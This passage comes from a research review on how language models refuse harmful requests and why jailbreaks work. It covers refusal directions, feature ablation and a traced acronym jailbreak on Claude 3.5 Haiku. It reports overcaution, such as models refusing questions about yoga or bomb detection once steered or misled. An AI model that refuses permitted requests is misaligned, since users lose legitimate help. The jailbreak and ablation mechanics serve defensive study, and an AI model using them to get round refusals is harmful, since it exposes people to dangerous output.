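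Gorton and Lewis then looked for the same effect in ResNet18, an image classifier. Nobody knows the true number of features in such a network, so they measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of versions that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. For a given number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they cannot think of another explanation. Shi and colleagues are less convinced, because nobody has tested what else could affect the reconstruction error. For example, adversarial training might simplify activations in ways unrelated to overlap between features.

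Even where superposition falls, the network may be robust for another reason. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training causes networks to abandon features that small changes can easily disrupt, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. The paper tests this with synthetic data in which the researchers choose which features are fragile. A network without fragile features should be harder to attack even if overlap plays no part, so we can't tell from a correlation between robustness and low superposition whether losing fragile features or reducing overlap is responsible. But the abandoned features also had more interference than the ones the networks kept, so both explanations could be partly right.

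According to Shi and colleagues, another study, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), estimates an effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread across a sparse autoencoder. Adversarial training raised this number for simple tasks in networks with spare capacity, and lowered it for complex tasks or small networks. The two studies measured different things, and neither could measure the true number of features directly. It is too early to conclude that adversarial training reduces superposition in general, or that reducing superposition would make a language model robust.

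### Attacks on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also tested vision transformers. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores and varied its width, then attacked the images with changes too small for people to notice. For each class $c$, they calculated $w_c^\top(w_t - w_s)$ from the final layer's weights and compared it with how much the attack raised or lowered that class's score. They left out the source class $s$ and the target class $t$, whose scores must change for the attack to work.

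In one example, an attack that made a network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlation was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

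Some of this correlation follows from the design. With only two dimensions for ten classes, there are few ways to move towards one class without moving towards or away from others. The narrowest layer also reduced the network's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 58.7%. But the researchers found a similar pattern without a narrow layer when they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers often use in training. The number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

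Networks with less interference were not clearly safer, which is the main difficulty for a broader claim. Shi and colleagues note that accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the width of the layer changed. Overlap among the class directions therefore helps explain what the attacks looked like, but not why the networks were vulnerable. Interference in earlier layers might explain the vulnerability, but this experiment did not measure it.

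Gorton and Lewis looked at earlier layers in ResNet18. If an attack works through many overlapping features, an attacked image should activate more of them than an ordinary image does. In the network's last stage, ordinary images activated an average of 126 autoencoder features, while images altered by a strong, multi-step attack activated 351. A weaker, single-step attack raised the number only to 128. The result for the strong attack fits the theory, but any unnatural image might activate extra features in an autoencoder trained on ordinary ones.

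### Interference weights

Superposition also creates interference weights, which are unwanted connections between features. Because so many features share the residual stream, the direction one feature writes to can overlap with the direction another reads from, even if the two features are unrelated.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) revisited the toy networks of 2022 to study these connections. An ideal network would connect each feature only to its own output, so any connection from one feature to another's output is interference. They considered two definitions of interference. The first compares each weight with its value in an ideal network that has room for every feature. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't make the model's predictions worse. The second is easier to apply to a real model because nobody knows the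 ideal weights.

When Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points, the useful weights were similar in both, but the interference weights were unrelated. In a more complicated toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, many interference weights were as large as useful ones, so a researcher can't separate the two by discarding small weights alone. Olah and colleagues describe all of these results as very preliminary.

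*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports interference weights in a real transformer with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Writing out every connection between its tokens, positions, features and outputs as a separate weight produces about 331 million weights.

One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model has to finish by predicting "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output raises the score of "utions", a fragment that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model gets the answer right anyway because other contributions lower the score of "utions". The model's three main paths each give their highest score to a different wrong token, but all of them give "E" a fairly high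 score, so "E" has the highest total.

Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities on average, and its helpfulness, which is how much the model's loss rises when they remove it. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from the same token. Across the model, the most effective weights were nearly all helpful, while harmful weights had smaller effects. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from a starting value of about 3.4. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats.

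These results are reassuring about ordinary text but less so about attacks. Effectiveness is an average over training data, so a weight can score close to zero because its source and target are rarely relevant at the same time, or because other paths cancel it. An attacker may be able to change either condition. Anthropic's researchers found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. If an unusual prompt activated both features in such a pair, the connection between them could begin to matter.

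Developers also can't remove just one harmful connection by editing the model's own parameters, because each connection is a product of matrices that many others share.

### Can alignment researchers ignore these weights?

Olah and colleagues think the importance of interference weights may depend on the purpose of the analysis. Robustness researchers have reason to examine these weights because they are a suspected cause of adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues tentatively suggest that alignment researchers may be able to set interference weights aside and concentrate on the useful weights. Training produced the useful weights because they improve the model's predictions, while interference weights are essentially noise.

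The authors are not fully convinced of this. They say that the claim needs serious scrutiny, and that interference weights may matter less for alignment but still be relevant. They believe the answer may decide whether anyone can explain a whole model from its weights, rather than one prompt at a time.

Jailbreaks show why it is hard to separate whether a model refuses a harmful request (alignment) from whether it still refuses when an attacker rewrites the request (robustness). An analysis that left out interference weights could correctly describe how a model refuses ordinary harmful requests and still miss a way to make it comply.

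### Tests in language models

Researchers who steer language models often see side effects that look like interference. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes how changing one feature in the residual stream also changes the influence of other features whose directions are closely aligned with it. The paper is about ways to reduce these side effects and includes no tests of attacks.

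Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, tried to exploit interference and noted that very little earlier work had done so in language models. They used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M that had unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. Large overlaps were uncommon. In a typical layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5% of pairs overlapped by less than 0.1.

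When Gong and colleagues steered one feature in a pair, the model's next-token predictions shifted towards words associated with the other. As the interference formula predicts, the shift was larger for pairs with more overlap, even after the researchers controlled for similarity in meaning. But the effect was about a hundred times weaker in GPT-2 small than in Pythia-70M. The researchers also recorded the steering strength that worked best for each sentence, so the results are best cases.

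A second method steered along the gradient of a token that strongly activates the unrelated feature, and its effects were about ten times larger. But these effects hardly depended on how much the features overlapped, and gradients from unrelated features worked better than gradients from the target feature. The larger effects are therefore poor evidence for interference.

Both methods need access to the model's activations, which most attackers don't have. Gong and colleagues also tested prompts, by adding text that activates an unrelated but overlapping feature. They took words from the two small models and tried them on three larger chat models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They measured how often words of a chosen type, such as place names, rose into the model's top 30 predictions. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model, where some of the gains were largest:

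| Target type | Words from the target feature itself | Unrelated, high overlap | Unrelated, lower overlap | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| locations | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.1% | 24.5% |
| numbers | 25.6% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| science | 67.3% | 48.2% | 43.6% | 42.2% |
| people | 46.3% | 21.9% | 21.1% | 19.6% |
| animals | 49.3% | 32.8% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| emotions | 51.5% | 44.9% | 40.6% | 40.4% |
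| colours | 76.9% | 19.1% | 17.9% | 18.4% |
| time | 78.3% | 36.9% | 36.7% | 37.7% |

Words linked to high-overlap features usually did slightly better than random words. Across the three larger models and eight types of target, they ranged from 2.1 percentage points worse to 6.0 points better. In the two small models, where the researchers had measured the overlaps, these words beat random ones in only 9 of 16 comparisons. If interference were the main cause, the effect should be at least as reliable in those models as in models whose overlaps nobody had measured.

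Some of the pairs that the small models share may not be accidental. Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for hidden links between the features in such pairs, and at least one model found a plausible link in 27.7% of cases. Both models marked the name "Beethoven" and expressions of frustration as unrelated, but the researchers suggest a link, since texts about the composer often discuss his deafness. If training placed two features close together because their subjects tend to appear together, their interaction could be partly learned, which would help explain why it occurs in different models.

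This study measured changes in next-token predictions and did not test whether a model would comply with a request it should refuse. It also steered only one overlapping feature at a time, in one layer, whereas the attacks that work in toy networks and image classifiers combine small contributions from many features.

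## How models refuse harmful requests

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, so refusal depends heavily on learned interactions between features. In outline, features for particular dangers activate features for harmful requests in general. These activate refusal features, which make the opening words of a refusal more likely. Researchers disagree about the later stages, which they have described as one direction, several directions, or separate representations of harm and refusal.

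### An advertisement for bleach and ammonia

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or one for cleaning with ammonia. It refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas. To refuse, the model has to combine the two words with a fact that the request doesn't mention.

Lindsey and colleagues traced this refusal with an attribution graph. The model's refusals usually begin "I apologize", so they worked backwards from the word "I". In the graph, features for bleach and ammonia lead to features for the danger of mixing cleaning products, which lead to features for harmful requests. These lead to features for situations in which the assistant should refuse, and then to features that promote "I" as the start of a refusal. The last three groups overlap, so the number of stages depends on how the researchers grouped the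 features. The graph also includes features for a person making a request to an assistant.

The model also has features for warning a user about a danger, but the assistant and refusal features inhibit them. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training pushed the model strongly towards apologizing and refusing, even where a warning would have been appropriate.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed different groups of features. When they suppressed the features for the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia, the refusal and warning features weakened and the model wrote the advertisement. It eventually added a warning, because the researchers had not suppressed any features on the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its reply. When they suppressed the harmful-request features instead, the model still had information about the danger and wrote something closer to a public safety notice. Suppressing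 the features for a person and an assistant made the model open with a warning, as we would expect if those features normally inhibit the warning.

These results support the order of the stages. Suppressing the knowledge of the danger disabled the later stages, while suppressing the harmful-request features left that knowledge in place. But the results come from one prompt, and the researchers pushed the features to two or three times their normal strength in the negative direction, which is a much larger change than switching them off.

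### From particular dangers to a general refusal

Lindsey and colleagues estimated the connections between features across all prompts to find out whether other refusals use the same parts. They traced the connections back from a general harmful-request feature to features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail, that are also active outside conversations with an assistant. They also traced the connections forward from the general feature and found refusal features in later layers.

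They then built attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Several dozen features consistently influenced the model's refusals and were strongly connected to one another. This is good evidence that the model reuses refusal features for many kinds of harm. The features also fell loosely into several groups with different meanings, so the model does more than apply a single test for harm.

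To explain this structure, Lindsey and colleagues propose that a model learns many separate concepts of harm during pretraining, when it is trained to predict general text. They suggest that fine-tuning, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, connects these concepts to general harmful-request features, which then trigger refusal. In support, they report that the features for particular harms are mostly active on the kind of text used in pretraining, while the general ones are mostly active in conversations where someone makes a harmful request.

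They also found very few refusal features in transcoders trained only on pretraining text. This is limited evidence that refusal features come from fine-tuning, because a transcoder learns features that are active in its training text, and general text contains few requests to an assistant. The transcoders could therefore have missed refusal features that the model acquired before fine-tuning. Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning would be a more direct test.

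Experiments on a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2b-it, support the link from particular dangers to refusal. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) wrote three harmless requests that they expected the model to come close to refusing. It complied with all three. For each request, they found features that could push the model towards refusal, often by representing the request as harmful. For example, when the request was about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, a feature for infectious disease could trigger a refusal. The link can therefore also make a model refuse legitimate requests.

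### One direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gave an influential earlier account that was much simpler. It took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions as a direction. It did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, all now at least two years old.

In every model tested, a direction in the activations controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, but scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes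 and conspiracies, subjects close to those that models refuse to discuss.

Arditi and colleagues selected each direction from many candidates because it controlled refusal well, so their result shows that such a direction exists, but not that it is the only one. They also said the direction's meaning was unclear. It could represent harm, danger or refusal, because harmful requests differ from harmless ones both in their content and in how the model responds.

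Some models also continued to refuse requests after the direction was removed. When Llama 2 7B had its standard system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), removing the direction led to harmful answers on 22.6% of test requests, compared with 79.9% without it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models. Llama 2 therefore seems to have some way of refusing that doesn't rely entirely on this direction.

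### Many parts, one signal

A single direction can control refusal even if many parts of the model compute it. Suppose each component $k$ adds an output $o_k$ to the residual stream, and later layers decide whether to refuse by reading the stream along a direction $r$. The reading is

$$r^\top h = \sum_k r^\top o_k$$

Suppose ten attention heads each contribute 1 along the refusal direction, and a refusal needs a total of 4. Removing one head leaves 9 and removing five leaves 5, so the model still refuses in both cases. Removing the direction cancels all ten contributions, so the model stops refusing. Adding 4 along the direction produces a refusal even if no head has detected any harm. The direction is a bottleneck between the parts of the model that recognise a harmful request and the parts that write the refusal, but identifying it doesn't explain how either works.

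Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction and found that they normally attended to the harmful instruction. In early experiments on another open chat model, removing a set of heads that could induce refusal did not stop the model from refusing, but subtracting those heads' average signal did. Other components must have been able to supply the same signal, either all along or through self-repair once the heads were gone.

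### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They wanted directions that made refusal steadily more likely as the researchers added more of them, and that made the model answer harmful requests when removed, without changing its answers to harmless ones. They found whole regions of such directions, in the shape of a cone:

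$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \text{not all zero}\Big\}$$

The $b_i$ are perpendicular directions that form the edges of the cone, and any sum of them with non-negative coefficients should also control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the directions inside the cone controlled refusal poorly. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller Qwen models did.

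A cone does not prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because a single reading direction can also produce one. Suppose later layers read a refusal signal of strength $s$ along a direction $w$, and $N$ perpendicular directions all make the same angle with $w$ and add up to a vector that points along it. Adding any one of them strengthens the signal. Removing any one leaves

$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

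Removing one of two directions halves the signal, which might be enough to prevent a refusal, while removing one of five leaves 80% of it. A single mechanism could therefore look like a cone whose edges become less effective as the number of dimensions grows, which is roughly the pattern Wollschläger and colleagues observed.

They have better evidence for several mechanisms from a test of independence. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers may use one to compute the other. When the researchers removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition for two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$, which is that at every layer $l$

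$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu\big)$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the activation vector and $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is the same vector after the researchers have removed $\mu$ throughout the model. Removing either direction must leave the other as strongly represented as before.

Wollschläger and colleagues trained directions to meet this condition as closely as possible, and found several that still affected refusal far more than random directions did. Gemma 2 2B gave more harmful answers as they removed more of these directions together, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the single direction found by averaging. Combining directions that averaging found at different layers brought no such increase. When the researchers optimised input text to weaken one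 of the trained directions, the model complied with 36% of harmful requests.

However, Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction towards the same example answers, generated with the help of the older averaging method. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Their condition also measures only how strongly the activations point along each direction, so two directions could meet it and still feed the same later computation. *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that refusal is nonlinear as well as multidimensional, in which case no set of directions would describe it completely.

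One way to reconcile these results is to separate whether a model refuses from how it refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. Steering along any of them has much the same effect on whether the model refuses, but can change the style of the refusal. The paper describes a core of features shared by all the categories and others specific to each. Lindsey and colleagues similarly found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that were influential across many prompts but fell into loose groups.

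### Separate representations of harm and refusal

Directions computed from harmful and harmless requests may mix the model's assessment of the request with its tendency to decline. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two by reading activations at two positions. They took a harm direction from the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens that the chat format adds between the instruction and the model's reply.

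Positive steering along the harm direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas positive steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' assessment of the request. Zhao and colleagues also found cases in which a model refused a request that it had internally represented as harmless. *Minionese* (2026) summarises the reverse result for jailbreaks, in which a model may still represent a request as harmful even though the attack has suppressed its refusal.

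The more recent *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) calculated the harm direction in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the token at the end of the instruction explained the direction's readings. If harmful examples tend to end in different tokens from harmless ones, the direction may partly detect the ending. This makes it less reliable as a detector of harm, but doesn't invalidate the steering results, which measure what a direction causes.

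Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the same distinction using features. They found the features most important to refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven categories of harmful request. They called the features that appeared in every category "refusal features" (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest "harm features". Setting the refusal features to negative values made the models comply more often than doing the same to the harm features.

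The researchers then tested whether harm features drive refusal features. Pushing the harm features to negative values reduced the refusal features' activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to a random set of features 100 times larger reduced it by only 5% and 19%. The probability of the reply beginning with "I" fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets.

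To see what jailbreaks do to these features, Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions of the same requests that the models refused. The table shows how much lower each group's activity was in the disguised version:

| Model | Outcome of the disguised request | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | model complied | 73% | 49% |
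| Gemma-2-2B | model refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | model complied | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | model refused | 10% | 5% |

Successful jailbreaks suppressed refusal features much more than failed ones did. In Llama, the harm features stayed almost as active as before, so these attacks seem to have weakened the link between harm features and refusal features. In Gemma, the harm features also weakened considerably, so the attacks may have acted at an earlier stage.

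The labels for the two groups are less certain than the numbers. Yeo and colleagues sorted features by whether they appeared in every category. A feature for harmful requests in general would also appear in every category, so their refusal features may include some that Lindsey and colleagues would place one stage earlier. Yeo and colleagues also searched only among features roughly aligned with the older refusal direction, which could exclude parts of the circuit that work differently.

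### Refusal features that are normally inactive

Some features matter to refusal only after others have been removed. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 861 harmful prompts and identified sets of features whose removal made a model comply. Before any were removed, 77 of the 110 features identified in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on prompts where they seemed to matter.

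When the researchers left these silent features alone and removed only the active ones, the models refused more often. Llama complied with 372 prompts, down from about 600, and Gemma with 103, down from about 280. Prakash and colleagues conclude that removing active features can switch on silent ones, which then help restore refusal. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen active features almost never made either model comply, so general damage doesn't explain the results.

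It is less clear that the dormant features are a backup for recognising harm. In Llama, about three-quarters of them switched on at chat-format tokens, nearly all at the token that marks the beginning of the text. A transformer's activations at that token can't depend on the request, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. These features must have switched on because the researchers' intervention changed the activations there. They can still affect the reply, since later positions can attend to the first token, but they contain no information about the request. Yeo and colleagues excluded this token from their own analysis because it comes before any harmful content and has unusually large activations.

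The evidence is somewhat better in Gemma, where the dormant features activated on a wider range of tokens. When Prakash and colleagues amplified these features during harmless requests, the model first described meditation as harmful and then, at higher strengths, refused to discuss it. In Llama, the same experiment produced only garbled replies with a hint of "no". Many of the dormant features in both models appeared to concern punctuation or programming, and sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points often find different features, so the exact list of features is probably unreliable, even if refusal is redundant.

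### How steering produces a refusal

Most of these studies change a direction or feature and measure the reply, without tracing what happens in between. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) looked for the circuit through which steering changes the reply. They steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from refusal, and measured which connections after the steered layer affected the words the models then produced.

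About 10% of the connections reproduced 85% of the effect on the output, and the connections outside the circuit reproduced almost none of it. In two of the models, the researchers also compared steering directions produced by three methods. These directions were not very alike, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but about 90% of the connections in the smaller of any two circuits also appeared in the larger one. A circuit found with one direction also worked for the others, while random circuits twice the size reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

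This helps explain how researchers can find so many different refusal directions. Different directions can feed the same later connections, so the number of directions that work is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. The comparison doesn't rule out independent mechanisms, because Cheng and colleagues tested directions from only three methods, all applied at one layer in each model, and left out the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

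Steering worked mainly by changing what information attention heads copied, and very little by changing which tokens they attended to. When the researchers held every attention pattern at its unsteered value, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. When they held the copied information fixed instead, it lost 64%. Blocking steering's direct effect on the MLP layers also removed about 45% of its overall effect.

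They also calculated what each head would output if it received only the steering direction, and which words that output favoured. One head in Gemma 2 2B favoured words such as "forbidden" and "prohibition" regardless of which method produced the direction, and other heads favoured words about harm. The steering directions therefore seem to carry information about both harm and refusal, even if a model can represent the two separately.

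These results describe what happens after a refusal signal has entered the model. Attention patterns may still be essential earlier, when the model has to combine information from the words that make a request harmful. In the bleach-and-ammonia example, information about both words has to reach the same position before the model can detect the danger of mixing the chemicals.

### Links in series

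To refuse in this way, the model has to recognise the subject, connect it with a danger, register that someone is asking for something harmful, activate its refusal features and begin its reply with a refusal. If each step worked on 99% of some unusual type of prompt, and the steps failed independently, all five would work on about 95%. An attacker can do much better than chance by searching for prompts that make the least reliable step fail. Redundancy within one step offers only partial protection, because all the heads and backup features that write the refusal signal may depend on the model first recognising the danger.

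When a failure occurs later in the chain, the model can still represent a danger without refusing the request. Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its harm-feature activity during successful jailbreaks, and Claude 3.5 Haiku still represented the mixture as dangerous when the researchers suppressed its harmful-request features. This representation led Claude to write a safety notice instead of an advertisement, so the features for warning users may provide some protection when refusal fails.

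Developers could also try to strengthen the link between a model's representation of harm and its refusal. *HARC* (2026) proposes fine-tuning that couples the harm and refusal directions in both the prompt and the response. This could make it harder for an attack to suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, but it would do less against a prompt that prevents that representation from forming.

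## One jailbreak traced step by step

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published an analysis of a jailbreak that partly worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt gives a nonsense phrase of four words whose first letters spell "bomb", asks the model to put the letters together and explain how to make what they spell, and tells it to answer at once without reasoning step by step. The model wrote "BOMB" and then a sentence that began to give instructions. In the next sentence, it said it could not provide detailed instructions because doing so would be unethical and possibly illegal.

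For comparison, the researchers made the same request in plain words, and the model refused from the start. In the attribution graph for that refusal, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These features and the word "make" together activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Harmful-request and refusal features then activate, as they did for bleach and ammonia.

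The features for making a bomb work like a logical AND, activating only when the model combines the topic (bombs) with what the user wants to do (make one). This lets the model still answer questions such as how to detect a bomb. The puzzle keeps the model from combining the two until it has already begun to answer.

### Four letters but no word

The attribution graph for the model's first word, "BOMB", suggests that the model writes it without having worked out what the request is about. For each word in the phrase, the model combines the word with features for extracting initials, and the result favours outputs with that word's initial in the right place. These operations run in parallel and contribute to the output separately. The graph shows no point at which the model joins the letters into a representation of a bomb, so nothing activates the features that would normally recognise the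 danger.

Adding up each letter's separate contribution is enough to choose the right word. Suppose each letter adds 3 to the logit of every candidate with that letter in the right position. "BOMB" gains 12, while a candidate with one wrong letter gains 9. If nothing else separates them, "BOMB" is about 20 times as likely, even though no part of the model has detected the whole word. If one letter's contribution is missing, candidates that differ only in that letter are tied.

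The real model showed signs of this weakness. One group of features for the letter B did not raise the score of "BOMB", which surprised the researchers. The model almost always got the first three letters right, but it ended the word incorrectly roughly 10% of the time, for example by adding an extra letter. A model that identified the word before writing it would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

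The evidence for this stage comes from the graph and the spelling mistakes, not steering. The graph is better evidence that the letters contribute in parallel than that the concept is completely absent, because the error nodes could contain a weak representation of the word.

### The word without the request

Once the model had written "BOMB", it no longer had to assemble the letters, because the word was now part of the text it read to predict what came next. It still continued with "To make a bomb" instead of refusing. The graphs for these words show mainly copying, induction and grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal.

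A graph of active features can't explain why other features stayed inactive, so Lindsey and colleagues also looked at features related to harm and refusal. Two plausible candidates were active on "BOMB", but at only about 30% and 10% of the maximum they reached during the plain request. Two more were active just before the reply began, at around 2% of their level in the plain request.

According to the researchers, the model had represented the topic and the request for instructions separately, and its attention heads had not yet combined them. In the plain request, "make" and "bomb" are almost next to each other, but in the puzzle the user asks how to make "one", which refers to a word the user never writes. The model has to connect that request to a word in its own reply, and it seems to have done so only after restating the request as "To make a bomb".

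To test this, Lindsey and colleagues supplied the missing connection. They activated a feature for making a bomb, which normally became active on the later word "bomb", on "BOMB" at ten times its later strength. This activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. They also amplified early features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts. At the strengths they tried, this never made refusal the most likely outcome, although it could raise the probability of refusal from almost nothing to 6%.

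This is the best causal evidence in the case study. It shows that a representation of making a bomb can trigger refusal at a point where the model would otherwise comply, and that strengthening the representation of the topic alone is much less effective. It doesn't show why the representation of making a bomb failed to form earlier. Ten times the normal activity is also a large change, so the test provides little evidence about how active the feature must be for an ordinary refusal.

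The explanation based on attention heads is still a hypothesis. The steering test produced a refusal only when the researchers allowed attention patterns to change, so the graph is missing some of the path from the feature to the refusal. Kamath and colleagues later developed a method for explaining attention that could help, but they don't apply it to this jailbreak in their published examples, and they leave entity binding (how models link related items in a text) to future work.

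### Refusing in the middle of a sentence

By the time the model has written "To make a bomb", it has connected the topic with the request. Both bomb-making features that were active in the plain request are active again, at about 80% of their earlier level. The model could now refuse, but it has also started a sentence that calls for an explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues examined the likely continuations at each point in this sentence. Immediately after "To make a bomb", the model had about a 5% chance of writing "I" and going on to refuse. Adding about 2.9 to the logit of "I" would have made a refusal as likely as not. One word later, around 30% of completions avoided giving details, for example by mentioning unspecified chemicals and then declining to say more. Once the model had named a first ingredient, it was very likely to continue the list until it reached a comma or a full stop.

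The chance of backing out therefore didn't decline steadily as the answer went on, probably because it depended on what could grammatically come next. Before the first ingredient, a vague phrase fits and leaves room for a refusal, but in the middle of a list almost nothing fits except another item. The probabilities are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because naming an ingredient changes the answer's content as well as its grammar.

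After the full stop, the model wrote "However" and declined to continue. In the graph for this word, harmful-request features combine with features for the start of a new sentence. Another group of refusal features makes "However" less likely and favours "I", the usual first word of a direct refusal. The two ways of refusing therefore compete with each other as well as with continuing the answer.

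The researchers set the new-sentence features to zero. When they kept the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly instead. When they let the attention patterns change, it continued to comply with the request. The new-sentence features therefore help start the refusal, mainly by changing the attention patterns. In the graph, these features had appeared to affect only the wording. The experiment shows that the sentence break matters, but it doesn't identify which heads respond to it or what information they move.

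### Why "constructive interference" is misleading here

Lindsey and colleagues use the term "constructive interference" to describe how the letters together promote "BOMB". The term comes from physics, where overlapping waves can add up to a larger one. It doesn't refer here to interference between features with overlapping directions. Each letter provides useful evidence about the answer, so the letters reinforce one another, as the two paths do when the model adds 36 and 59.

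It makes sense for training to produce this interaction, since the same procedure decodes harmless acronyms. The later stages also depend on interactions that are usually helpful. Restating a question is a normal way to begin an answer, and a finished sentence is usually better than one that breaks off. Requiring the model to connect "make" with "bomb" before it refuses is usually helpful too, since otherwise it might refuse the question about detecting a bomb.

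The jailbreak works because the model writes the dangerous word before it has represented the concept, and starts a sentence of instructions before it has connected the concept with the request. By then, the tendency to finish the sentence works against refusal. An attack that used geometric interference would instead activate unrelated features whose directions overlap with those of the features involved in refusal.

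The distinction affects which defences could help. Giving every feature its own perpendicular direction would remove geometric interference, but the model could still spell out a word without representing its meaning, and would still tend to finish its sentences. Lindsey and colleagues' findings can be explained without interference, but they didn't measure overlap between the features in this case, so interference may have made some difference, perhaps to the weak activity of the harm features on "BOMB".

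### The version that failed

The same group described a related attempt that failed a month later in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results. This prompt lists the letters with spaces between them instead of hiding them in a phrase. The researchers had expected the disguise to bring the model closer to complying than the plain request did, but it made the model more likely to refuse.

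The difference is clearest when the user asks a harmless question about detecting a bomb:

| How the word appears | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| in plain text | refuses | answers |
| as letters with spaces between them | refuses | refuses |
| as the initials of a phrase | starts to comply, then refuses | answers |

The researchers tried the harmless question because of the attribution graph for the spaced-out version. In that graph, they found no features specifically for making a bomb, and the word "make" had little influence on the refusal. This suggested that the model would still refuse if "make" were changed to "detect", and it did. The model also refused when the user asked how to detect a bomb and spelled "bomb" with spaces between the letters, without any instruction to put them together.

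These results complicate the explanation of the first jailbreak. Connecting the topic with the request can trigger refusal, but the model evidently has a second route to refusal that doesn't depend on what the user wants to do. This route blocks the disguised request for instructions, but it is a poorly targeted defence because it also blocks requests for safety information, and using the acronym bypasses it completely.

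### Coherence can also prolong a refusal

When the model refused the harmless question about detecting explosives, it said that it didn't provide advice about creating them. The researchers traced the word "creating" to a combination of the topic and the refusal's opening words. Those words began a sentence that needed a harmful activity to complete it, and making a bomb was a plausible choice.

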